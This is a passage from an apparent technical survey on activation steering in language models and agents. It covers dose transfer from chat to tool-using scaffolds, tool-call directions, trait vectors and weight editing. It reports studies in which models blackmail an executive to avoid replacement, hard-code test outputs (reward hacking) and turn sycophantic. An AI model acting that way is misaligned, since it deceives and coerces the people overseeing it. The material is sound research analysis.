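If later reasoning had corrected the disturbance, steering should also fade in other reasoning models, but it mostly doesn't. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used vectors for emotions such as fear to change how Qwen3-4B chose between gambles. Steering only the reasoning, and not the final answer, did not reliably make the shift smaller. Vitenko's vector against doubt, described in the previous section, was still working in the 50th paragraph of an answer.

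Reasoning models may also revise their conclusions less than their style suggests. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), only 11% to 16% of attempts at a problem proposed more than one answer. Steering that suppressed backtracking made the models slightly less likely to recover from a wrong answer, and steering that encouraged it made them slightly more likely to recover. So reasoning does correct some errors, though the effect was small in these tests.

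A mismatch between the vector and the reasoning explains the failed transfer better. Liu and Sreedhar took their vector from a point before the reasoning began, and found that the way the model's activations separate biased from unbiased answers changes during the reasoning. A vector taken at the start may no longer point toward the bias a few hundred tokens later. The steering may also have been too weak. It had no effect when they applied it only to the final answer, but the vector had barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt either.

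The additional training may also have changed the mechanism. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested the same two kinds of model on a task in which the prejudiced choice was to label someone a criminal. The ordinary Llama model assigned that choice a probability of 0.8%, and the version with reasoning training assigned it 58.6%. If training can change a bias that much without any steering, a direction that controls the bias in one model need not control it in the other.

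R1-Distill models respond to vectors built from their own reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used these vectors on 500 tasks to control how often the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples. In newer work, *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its vector only from points in the reasoning that pass a stability test, and *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) uses separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer.

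Steering more often during the reasoning is a riskier remedy. *ChainSearch* (2026) compared steering once, before the first step of an arithmetic search, with steering before every step and at additional points in between. More frequent steering changed more of the 512 outcomes, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. Anyone moving to a reasoning model would therefore do better to extract a new vector from that model's reasoning and choose the dose again before steering more often or concluding that steering works poorly on it.

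## Moving a steering vector from chat to a tool-using agent

A model can answer questions in a chat or work as an agent inside a scaffold with the same weights. Anyone who tunes a steering vector in chat, where testing is quick and takes little compute, needs to know whether the vector still works at the same strength inside the scaffold.

### The midpoint dose

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, used vectors extracted from chat prompts to steer six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters toward or away from refusal. Pinto measured each of eight dose-response curves, which plot effect strength against dose, in both single-turn chat and an agent scaffold.

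The model received the same requests, word for word, in chat and in the agent setting, which used a ReAct scaffold. ReAct is a common format in which the model writes a thought, then an action such as a tool call, and then reads the result before it continues. The tools were dummies that always returned the same values. Each curve used 200 requests and had to include at least five doses, with the highest at least four times the lowest.

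The midpoint dose is the dose that produces half of the fitted effect. One common formula for a dose-response curve is

$$y(\alpha) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (m/\alpha)^h},$$

where $\alpha$ is the dose, $L$ is the level of the behaviour without steering, $U$ is the level it approaches at very high doses, and $h$ sets the steepness. At $\alpha = m$ the fraction equals one half of $U - L$, so $m$ is the midpoint. If the midpoint is higher in the agent than in chat, the agent needs a stronger dose for the same share of the effect.

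Llama-3.1-8B's midpoint, the dose that gives half the full effect, rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent, an increase of 21%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 33.0 to 20.6, a decrease of 38%. Someone who reused the chat midpoints in the agents would therefore miss the intended 50% effect on both models. If all the curves had a steepness of 4 (an invented value), the Llama agent would get only 32% of the full effect, and the Qwen agent would get 87%, which would bring it closer to the doses that damage its output.

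These are the changes for five of the curves:

| Model | Steering | Change in midpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | +1.0 | +0.8 to +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to +0.8 |

The sizes of these changes can't be compared across models because the doses aren't comparable. The direction of change is still meaningful, and it differs between models. Qwen2.5-3B may not have shifted at all.

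### Why a single ratio misleads

The first version of the study, from July 2026, used a simpler measure, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat. A ratio above 1 meant that steering had a larger effect in the agent. Across six models, the ratios ranged from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B.

In the revised version, Pinto recomputed the ratio at each dose over a wider range. In all five curves scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. Whether steering works better in the agent therefore depends on the dose.

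An invented example shows how this can happen with the same model and vector. The chat curve has a midpoint of 10 and a steepness of 2, and the agent curve has a midpoint of 8 and a steepness of 4. At a dose of 4, steering has 14% of its full effect in chat and 6% in the agent, an agent-to-chat ratio of 0.43. At a dose of 10, it has 50% in chat and 71% in the agent, a ratio of 1.42.

The ratio can also hide a difference between models. Pinto compared each dose on the Llama curve, whose midpoint rose, with each dose on the curves whose midpoints fell. In 9 of the 80 pairs, the ratios were too close to distinguish. For OLMo-2-7B, the midpoint clearly fell, but the July ratio was 1.24, with an interval that just included 1.

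The midpoint is also limited, because it describes only one point on the curve. If the agent curve were only the chat curve moved sideways, the ratio would stay on one side of 1. Pinto tested for a pure sideways shift and rejected it, so the curves must also differ in shape. Correcting only for the midpoint could still produce the wrong effect at a high or low dose.

### Where the shift comes from

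Pinto's measurements contradict the explanation that the vector simply gets weaker inside a longer prompt. Pinto measured how strongly the injected direction was present in a late layer, at a fixed place in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.16 times as strong in the agent as in chat, yet the agent needed a higher dose. On Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.975 times as strong, yet the agent needed a much lower dose. A probe on the same direction could therefore show normal steering in an agent whose behaviour had changed a lot. However, these readings come from the prompt and don't show what happens in the text the model then writes.

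The format instructions seem to matter most. Pinto built up the scaffold on Qwen2.5-7B one part at a time, adding a description of the agent's role, then the ReAct format, then the tool descriptions, then the working tool loop. The ratio rose by 0.36 in total. Adding the ReAct format raised it by 0.375, and no other part had a clear effect. The format also accounted for the increase on Gemma-2-9B and for a decrease on Yi-1.5-9B.

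The timing of the steering supports the same conclusion. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B only until the first tool result arrived, the effect was 42.0 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for steering throughout. Steering only after the first tool result had no effect. So in these short episodes, the model's behaviour changed because of how the scaffold presented the request, and the number of steps mattered little. If so, rewording the scaffold could also shift the dose, even for the same task.

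The steering had to continue while the model wrote. Pinto copied the entire steered state from the end of the prompt stage into an unsteered run of 40 requests and let the model continue without steering. The effect was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 50 points under continuous steering. Zhu and Zhu had found that steering one prompt token was often sufficient, but they worked with other models and tasks, so both results may hold.

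### How much weight the curves can bear

The weakest part of the study is the evidence that midpoints move in both directions, because only Llama-3.1-8B shows a clear increase. When a stricter rule drops the highest doses before the curve is fitted, Llama's midpoint still rises, but the interval for the change includes zero. Without the Llama result, all the clear shifts would be downward, and a general explanation might explain them. The conclusion that a chat dose doesn't carry over is safer, since the large decrease on Qwen2.5-7B is enough to support it.

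Pinto excluded two of the eight curves from the main conclusions because their midpoints lay at doses too high for a trustworthy comparison. One of these curves was for OLMo-2-7B steered toward refusal. At a dose of 43, none of the model's 200 chat replies was coherent, and only 2 of its replies as an agent were. The exclusions are reasonable, but they limit the results to models and doses for which steering still worked well enough to measure.

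The chat prompt also contained an instruction to comply, which the agent prompt lacked, so tools were not the only difference between the two settings. An earlier test suggested that the instruction had little effect, but it covered only one model at one steering strength.

Pinto tried to predict the shift without running the agent, by measuring how the model's internal state responded to the vector. When each of four existing curves was predicted from the other three, the average error was 0.28 dose units, compared with 9.39 for always guessing the average. But the method failed on the first new model. Four curves were too few to rule out a chance fit. For now, the only reliable way to find an agent's midpoint is to measure it.

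Pinto is the sole author, and an automated research loop designed and ran much of the work under Pinto's direction. The revision lists eight errors in the July version, including a claim that the effect can reverse direction, when it had only weakened. Nobody else has repeated the study. Its scaffold with dummy tools is much simpler than a real agent's and gives the agent no task to complete, so the curves don't show whether steering would have interfered with one.

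An experimenter can avoid transferring a vector from chat by extracting it from agent runs, as Yap (2026) did for broad traits such as autonomy, but the steering strength still has to suit the scaffold.

### A direction for calling tools

Only agents have to choose whether to call a tool, and this choice is well suited to steering because it is often made in a single token. Many models begin a tool call with a special marker, so the first token of a reply shows whether the model is calling a tool or answering in text.

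Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called its file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They computed a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over 300 pairs, at one layer and the last position of the prompt. On 200 new pairs, adding this vector produced a tool call in every "discuss" request, and subtracting it removed the call from every "write" request.

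The vector kept working when Gong and colleagues replaced the coding tool with web search, database queries or email. In all 100 pairs for each tool, adding the vector produced a call and subtracting it prevented one. But they kept only the vector's direction and rescaled its length for each new tool, using separate examples. The test therefore shows that the direction transfers, but not that the original length does.

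A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which an agent uses tools over many turns. For Qwen3-8B the conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, with 16 to 43 tools available. This time the researchers did not rescale the vector. The table shows how often it changed the model's next decision:

| Model | Tool calls prevented | Text replies turned into calls |
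|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors of the same length never produced a call and prevented at most 17.3% of calls, so the tool-call direction still has an effect in long conversations. The effect is uneven, and a model that responds well to steering toward calls may respond poorly to steering away from them, or the reverse. Unfamiliar material can't fully explain the gaps, because the vector for Qwen3.5-4B came from conversations in the same part of τ²-Bench as the test and still turned only 7.5% of text replies into calls.

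Part of the loss could occur because the vector was too weak for some turns. On Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the score of the tool-call marker by 7.4 in the original requests, which was enough to switch every reply from text to a tool call. In τ²-Bench it raised the score by 19.4 on average, yet 30% of the replies stayed as text. Many of those turns probably started much further from a tool call, like the gloomier starting state in the two-number example.

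Gong and colleagues didn't try other doses on τ²-Bench, but they did on requests that imply a tool call without asking for one. Increasing the dose by half raised the share of calls prevented on Granite-3.3-8B from 35.5% to 88.5%. At the higher dose, however, a random vector of the same length also prevented 27.5% of Granite's calls and 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

Format instructions also affect how likely the model is to call a tool before steering. After a neutral request, Qwen3-8B gave a tool call a probability of 85% with the full scaffold, nearly 100% with the format instructions alone, and practically zero without them. The choice of tools matters too. Asked to review some code, the model called a tool 4% of the time when its only tool wrote files, and every time when its only tool submitted reviews. An agent with different tools may therefore need a different steering dose for the same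 request.

Calling a tool is an unusually simple action, and steering toward a particular action can fail completely. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on an agent's last few reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how committed the agent was to its next action. But adding a vector associated with a chosen action made the agent take that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. The test covered only some layers and directions, and no vector was known to work on that model, so a better one may exist.

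### What happens to the answers

Gong and colleagues checked only the first token. They did not check whether the model picked a suitable tool, filled in its inputs correctly or finished the task.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, measured accuracy as well as tool calls. They had five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, begin each turn with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and steered only when the model was about to write a heading. Adding their vector discouraged tool calls, and removing its direction from the model's state encouraged them. One set of questions was mathematical, with code as the tool. The other needed up-to-date information, with web search as the tool. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

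| Condition | Calls, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Calls, current information | Accuracy, current information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.65 | 50.8% | 1.74 | 57.8% |
| Fewer calls | 0.48 | 46.4% | 1.44 | 45.8% |
| More calls | 3.25 | 46.4% | 2.97 | 45.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that discouraging tool calls is fairly safe in mathematics, where many calls are redundant, but harmful where the model needs outside information. The bottom row makes that explanation doubtful. Encouraging tool calls lowered accuracy as much as discouraging them did, on both sets of questions. With the vector meant to reduce calls, Mistral-Nemo made almost the same number as before on questions about current information (1.20 against 1.19), but its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%.

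Something other than the number of calls must account for much of the loss. Steering may disrupt the rest of the model's work, or the difference in prompts may be responsible, since the unsteered models used a tool prompt from earlier research and the steering method needed one with headings. Steering with a random vector under the same prompt would help separate these causes.

A third set of tasks required the agent to ask the user for missing details, as the invoice agent must before renaming a file. When Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward fewer questions, the average number of questions fell from 3.77 to 1.32, and one score for recovering the missing details fell from 54.8 to 16.3. When they steered it toward more questions, the average rose to 4.20 but the score fell to 15.5, so the second intervention would look successful if judged only by the number of questions.

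### Correcting a step and repairing a run

Steering can also correct individual mistakes instead of making a behaviour more or less common overall. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied the moment before an agent acts, when it can call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. They applied steering only when a probe detected signs of a particular kind of mistake.

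When a model has four possible actions, steering it away from a wrong one doesn't guarantee that it picks the right one. On Phi-3.5-mini, the probe triggered steering on 200 wrong decisions. Steering corrected 107 of them, changed 46 into a different mistake and left 47 as they were. The probe also triggered steering on 93 decisions that were already right, and steering made 52 of them wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions, which doesn't show how often steering failed or did harm.

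That gain also depends on how often the model was wrong before steering. Phi-3.5-mini made the right decision in only 264 of 548 cases. Steering corrected 38% of its wrong decisions and spoiled 20% of its right ones. If those rates held for an agent that is right 90% of the time, steering would correct about 38 of every 1,000 decisions and spoil about 177, lowering accuracy from 90% to 76%. At these rates, steering does more harm than good once the agent is right more than about two thirds of the time. An intervention that helps on a test made up largely of hard decisions can therefore lower accuracy over a long run of mostly routine ones.

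Steering worked better on Qwen3-8B. Li and Li tested it on 87 cases in which the model called a tool when it should have declined. Steering corrected 38 and turned 14 into a different mistake, while none of 59 random vectors corrected more than 8. Steering made no correct decisions wrong, but it activated on only six of them, so the true rate of harm could be as high as 39%.

Two of the seven models tested showed no sign that the chosen direction mattered. On Mistral-7B, for example, steering with that direction produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while random vectors produced an average net gain of 29.

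Li and Li call a decision repaired when it ends up right, other decisions suffer little damage, and there is enough data to be confident in the result. They did not let the agent continue afterward, so their study can't show whether correcting one step repairs the whole run. Suppose the invoice agent is about to rename a file and steering makes it ask the user instead. It could still ask about the wrong file or misread the answer, and if it had already renamed another file by mistake, the question would come too late to prevent that. To test whether a correction repairs the run, an experimenter would have to save the agent's state just before a mistake, continue from there with and without the correction, and compare how often each version completes the task.

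### What changes in the agent

For most of the models and vectors tested, steering still has an effect in the agent. The clearest change is in the steering strength needed. Nobody can yet predict this change, so experimenters have to choose the strength inside the scaffold they plan to use. This problem is manageable, and adjusting the strength during a run might ease it further.

Steering's effect on task performance is a bigger worry. In the one experiment here that scored the agents' answers, accuracy fell whichever direction the researchers steered. A steering strength that restores the right number of tool calls or refusals could still make the agent worse at its tasks, and researchers would only find out by scoring the finished work.

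## Asking for more complex behaviour

Gong and colleagues used a single direction to steer whether a model calls a tool, but much of what people want from an agent is more complicated. Playing a historical figure requires knowledge, following a client's formatting rules requires meeting several constraints at once, and putting two objects in a safe requires taking different actions in the right order.

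A fixed vector seems badly suited to all of these. It pushes the model the same way at every token, while an agent fetching an object has to search for it, pick it up and carry it. The vector can't contain that sequence, so at best it can make the model more likely to start and stick to a sequence it could already produce.

### Traits, roles and formats

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours in five groups. They built each vector from five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. GPT-4.1 then scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. These are the average trait scores for four of the groups, compared with simply prompting the same model:

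| Group | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth group, style and formatting, were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

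Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector might change how the model talks without drawing on facts about her life. (Weight editing aims to change what a model knows, but it has its own trouble with multi-step inference.) Their explanation fits the public figures, which also did worst when each group was steered at its best dose. It fits the other groups less well. At their best doses, stock characters and formats reached higher trait scores than personality traits and misaligned behaviour. A convincing pirate needs a lot of specific vocabulary, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole problem.

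For most behaviours, the trait score rose and then fell as the dose increased, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. These averages include all trials, so badly chosen doses may account for part of the gap. Bas and Novak also tried to predict which behaviours would respond, using the distance between the two sets of activations behind each vector, but this distance explained only 0.2% of the variation in trait scores.

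Some of the apparent successes may also come from steering damaging the model's replies. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over a prompt, but a reply that drifts from the question probably contains more unsupported statements, whatever behaviour the vector is meant to produce. In Raj's free-text tests, hallucination rose slightly whichever way the vector pointed. Bas and Novak steered only one model at one layer, so some of the behaviours they failed to steer might respond at another layer or in another model.

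Averages over many questions can also hide failures on individual ones. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this by steering Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets. For each question, they measured the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. A negative slope meant that the vector pushed the model away from the target. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. If the slope were +2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the rest, the average would still be positive, at +0.8, even though steering pushed the model the wrong way on 40% of the questions.

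Part of this variation came from the test format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled A instead of B, or "yes" instead of "no", even though the training examples were balanced. That bias may not matter in free text. Vectors also transferred best between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is more worrying for agents, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show. Researchers were still looking for the causes two years later, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

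An agent's input changes at every step as tool results come in, so even a vector that backfires on few inputs will probably backfire at some point in a long run.

### Five vectors that reduced questions to the user

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap tried to control five traits of an agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. For each trait, Yap built a steering vector by training a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder and converting the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream.

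Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and it called no tools in 38% of the 50 scenarios. Steering with the autonomy vector at a dose of 2 cut questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, a large increase of about one standard deviation.

But the other four vectors also reduced questions to the user. Yap measured every vector's effect on all five traits, in standard deviations, and summarised the result as a specificity ratio,

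$$\text{specificity ratio} = \frac{|\text{effect on the intended trait}|}{\text{largest } |\text{effect on any other trait}|}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the vector changes its own trait more than any other. None of the five reached 1:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 (autonomy) | 0.91 |
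| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 (tool use) | 0.69 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking | +0.40 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |

The ratio does not reflect the direction of an effect, so it does not show that the deference and persistence vectors lowered the scores they were supposed to raise.

Yap concludes that all five vectors act mainly on a single trait, the agent's readiness to act without asking. Yap's scoring of the traits weakens this conclusion. A run counted as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it asked at least once. Every run therefore counted as exactly one of the two, so neither the autonomy vector nor the deference vector could have had a ratio above 1. However, leaving the opposite trait's score out of each calculation doesn't change either ratio.

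A more serious problem is that this measure counts an agent that does nothing as autonomous, because it never asks questions. At a dose of 5, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls in every scenario, which would count as perfect autonomy. The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the two largest autonomy effects in the table, but Yap describes both as mainly suppressing questions without replacing them with other actions. The evidence for a real shift from asking to acting therefore comes from the other three vectors.

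Those three also differed in what they made the agent do. The unsteered agent never ran code. With the autonomy vector, running code made up 48% of its tool calls, while with the tool-use vector at a dose of 3, web searches made up 88%. An experimenter who stopped at a dose of 2 could easily have rejected the tool-use vector, because the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At a dose of 3, that share fell to 26%, and the agent made three times as many calls as it did unsteered.

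### Side effects when there are many actions to choose from

A shared effect like this also appears in ordinary chat. In the three models that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested, each vector changed roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours. One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. At one end, the model explained more and took more initiative, and at the other it was terse. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. Random vectors had almost no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't produce the pattern. About half of the side effects remained after the researchers removed the shared pattern, so steering also had more specific effects.

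Comparing vectors in advance wouldn't have revealed most of these effects. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation, and it can't work in general because the effects aren't symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In Yap's study, too, the vectors were nearly perpendicular, but most came from different layers, so the comparison is hard to interpret. A method in the forecasting study did better by estimating how a vector's effect spreads through later layers. It correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged.

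Specificity also varies between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with equally long vectors for other purposes. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824 on a normalised scale of effect, and none of the others scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, while three vectors that should have been irrelevant scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so the Qwen vector would have looked specific if random vectors had been the only controls. Yap tested only one model, also a Qwen, so other agents may be easier to steer selectively.

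Side effects can do more damage when an agent has more actions available. Suppose someone steers the invoice agent to ask fewer questions, and the vector also triples its chance of taking each action it shouldn't. If the only such action is deleting a file, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3% per step, the chance that it happens within 100 steps rises from about 10% to 26%. With five such actions, equally likely, the same vector at the same dose raises the chance that at least one happens from 39% to 78%.

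Testing the steered agent only on familiar inputs may miss such effects, and a long-running agent will keep receiving inputs that nobody tested. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving a model's general abilities, preserving behaviour closely related to the target, and preserving that related behaviour when inputs change. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but they became more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

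### Discouraging shortcuts in code

Coding agents sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. This is called reward hacking. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, tried to prevent it on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification. Code can pass only by violating the specification, so a pass counts as cheating. (An honest solution fails those tests, so legitimate solutions have to be identified in some other way.)

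The thesis extracted a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracted it at several layers. It compared steering only while the model read the prompt with steering throughout:

| Steering | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering throughout prevented cheating on about seven tasks, but it also prevented legitimate solutions to about ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hidden cheat does compared with an honest failure.

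Steering on the prompt alone cut the rates of cheating and legitimate solutions roughly in half, which could mean that the model became worse at coding. Steering throughout looks more selective, because it removed nearly all the cheating and less than half of the legitimate solutions. But there were only about eight cheats to begin with, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, the order reversed. Steering on the prompt eliminated cheating, and the model solved 31.3% of the tasks legitimately. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately. These percentages would fit a set of 16 tasks, in which case the difference in cheating is one task.

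The thesis suggests that the model largely commits to cheating while it reads the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* is consistent with this, since steering on the prompt led to less hacking and better accuracy than steering on the response. Yap also found that steering only the text the agent generated had no effect on autonomy. For refusal, however, Pinto found that steering had to continue while the model wrote. If the decision does happen during reading, it may happen repeatedly in a long run, because the agent reads new text after every tool call.

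### Emotion directions

One direction can change how often a model carries out a complicated plan. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. They defined the dose of each vector as a fraction of the residual stream's average length.

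Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model in a scenario where an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Unsteered, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering away from calm at the same strength raised it to 66%. Steering away from desperation or toward calm reduced it to zero.

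To blackmail someone, the model has to identify the leverage, connect it to its own situation, choose to use it and write a suitable email. The desperation vector came from stories on unrelated topics, so it presumably contained none of these steps. It changed how likely the model was to take them, and the model produced the details. This is good evidence that a single direction can control complex behaviour the model is already capable of.

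The blackmail rate alone can misleadingly make the strongest steering doses look safer. As Sofroniew and colleagues increased steering toward anger, blackmail peaked at a dose of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage and so didn't count as blackmail. Steering strongly away from calm often had the same result.

In a separate test, steering toward the calm vector made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Enough steering toward calm to prevent blackmail could therefore also make an agent more willing to go along with a user's bad plan.

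Sofroniew and colleagues also tested reward hacking, on seven coding tasks with impossible tests. Raising the dose of desperation from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the dose of calm over the same range reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. The pattern was fairly consistent across tasks. In one run steered toward desperation, the model cheated without any sign of emotion in its text, so a reader would have had no hint of the steering. Because nobody can complete these tasks honestly, the results can't show how well a calmer agent would do ordinary work, which is worth checking given the loss of legitimate solutions in the thesis.

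### Vectors from an agent's past runs

The best evidence that steering can help with longer sequences of actions comes from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*. They made agents better at their tasks by steering them with vectors built from the agents' own earlier attempts. An agent made 16 attempts at each training task. For each new task, the system retrieved the eight most similar training tasks and built a vector from them.

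The system could build this vector in two ways. One compared whole successful runs with whole failed ones. The other compared steps within failed runs, setting those that made valid progress against those that repeated a command or caused an error. Zhao and colleagues chose between them by expected length,

$$g = \begin{cases}\text{steps within runs} & \text{if } L_q > 1.5\,\bar{L},\\ \text{whole runs} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

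where $L_q$ is the average length of the successful runs among the retrieved tasks and $\bar{L}$ is the average length for the benchmark. Their reasoning is that long tasks tend to fail through local problems such as loops, and short ones through a bad plan.

They tested three models on four benchmarks. The scores for ALFWorld are success rates, and the others are average rewards:

| Benchmark | Turn limit | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
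|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 50 | 23.9 → 31.3 | 30.6 → 40.3 | 39.6 → 56.7 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 30 | 7.3 → 8.7 | 18.4 → 18.2 | 25.0 → 26.1 |
| BabyAI (tasks on a grid) | 20 | 27.0 → 31.9 | 18.8 → 19.0 | 11.7 → 14.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 15 | 32.2 → 43.5 | 44.8 → 48.0 | 46.3 → 48.2 |

Steering improved 11 of the 12 scores, whereas the thesis reported losses, but the gains don't follow task length. Both Qwen models gained the most by far on ALFWorld, which has the highest turn limit, but all three models gained almost nothing on ScienceWorld, which has the second highest. The benchmarks also differ in much more than length, and a turn limit isn't the number of steps a task requires. Comparing short and long tasks within ALFWorld, with and without steering, would be a much better test.

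On ScienceWorld, putting written workflows in the prompt raised scores by 3 to 5 points, while steering never added more than 1.4. The workflows may have supplied steps that the agents didn't know and the vectors lacked. On average over the four benchmarks, workflows beat steering for every model, and using both worked best. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 30.6 with neither, 36.3 with steering, 37.9 with workflows and 41.9 with both.

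Choosing the vector to suit the task seems to have been essential. When Zhao and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to make one fixed vector from an entire dataset, all three models did worse on average than with no steering. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 46.3 to 20.7. Some of the new method's advantage may come from how strongly it steers, because it uses the largest strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to their unsteered values.

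The vectors made from steps within failed runs don't need to encode the order of actions, because avoiding a command that has just failed is useful at every step. On its own, this kind of vector worked well on ALFWorld, while vectors from whole runs worked better on WebShop. But the agent still gets the same direction throughout a run, which Zhao and colleagues count as a limitation because searching for an object and putting it away require different behaviour.

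## Editing weights: more edits and longer chains of inference

Steering can make a model more likely to do something it can already do, but it seems poor at supplying facts. Weight editing is meant to add facts permanently. An agent that works for weeks might need many edits, and it would have to draw conclusions from the new facts and act on those conclusions. Many tests of weight editing only check whether the model can repeat the new fact.

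### A layer as a store of keys and values

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small feed-forward network that processes one token at a time. Its first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's state into a long list of numbers. Its second matrix turns that list into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key and the vector as the value stored under it. These are different from the keys and values in attention. On this view, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that makes the model likely to answer "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is.

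Their method, ROME, belongs to a family called locate-and-edit. To locate facts, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Hase and colleagues found that this tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, but the editing step works without it.

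That step replaces the second matrix, $W$, with a new matrix $\hat W$ that solves

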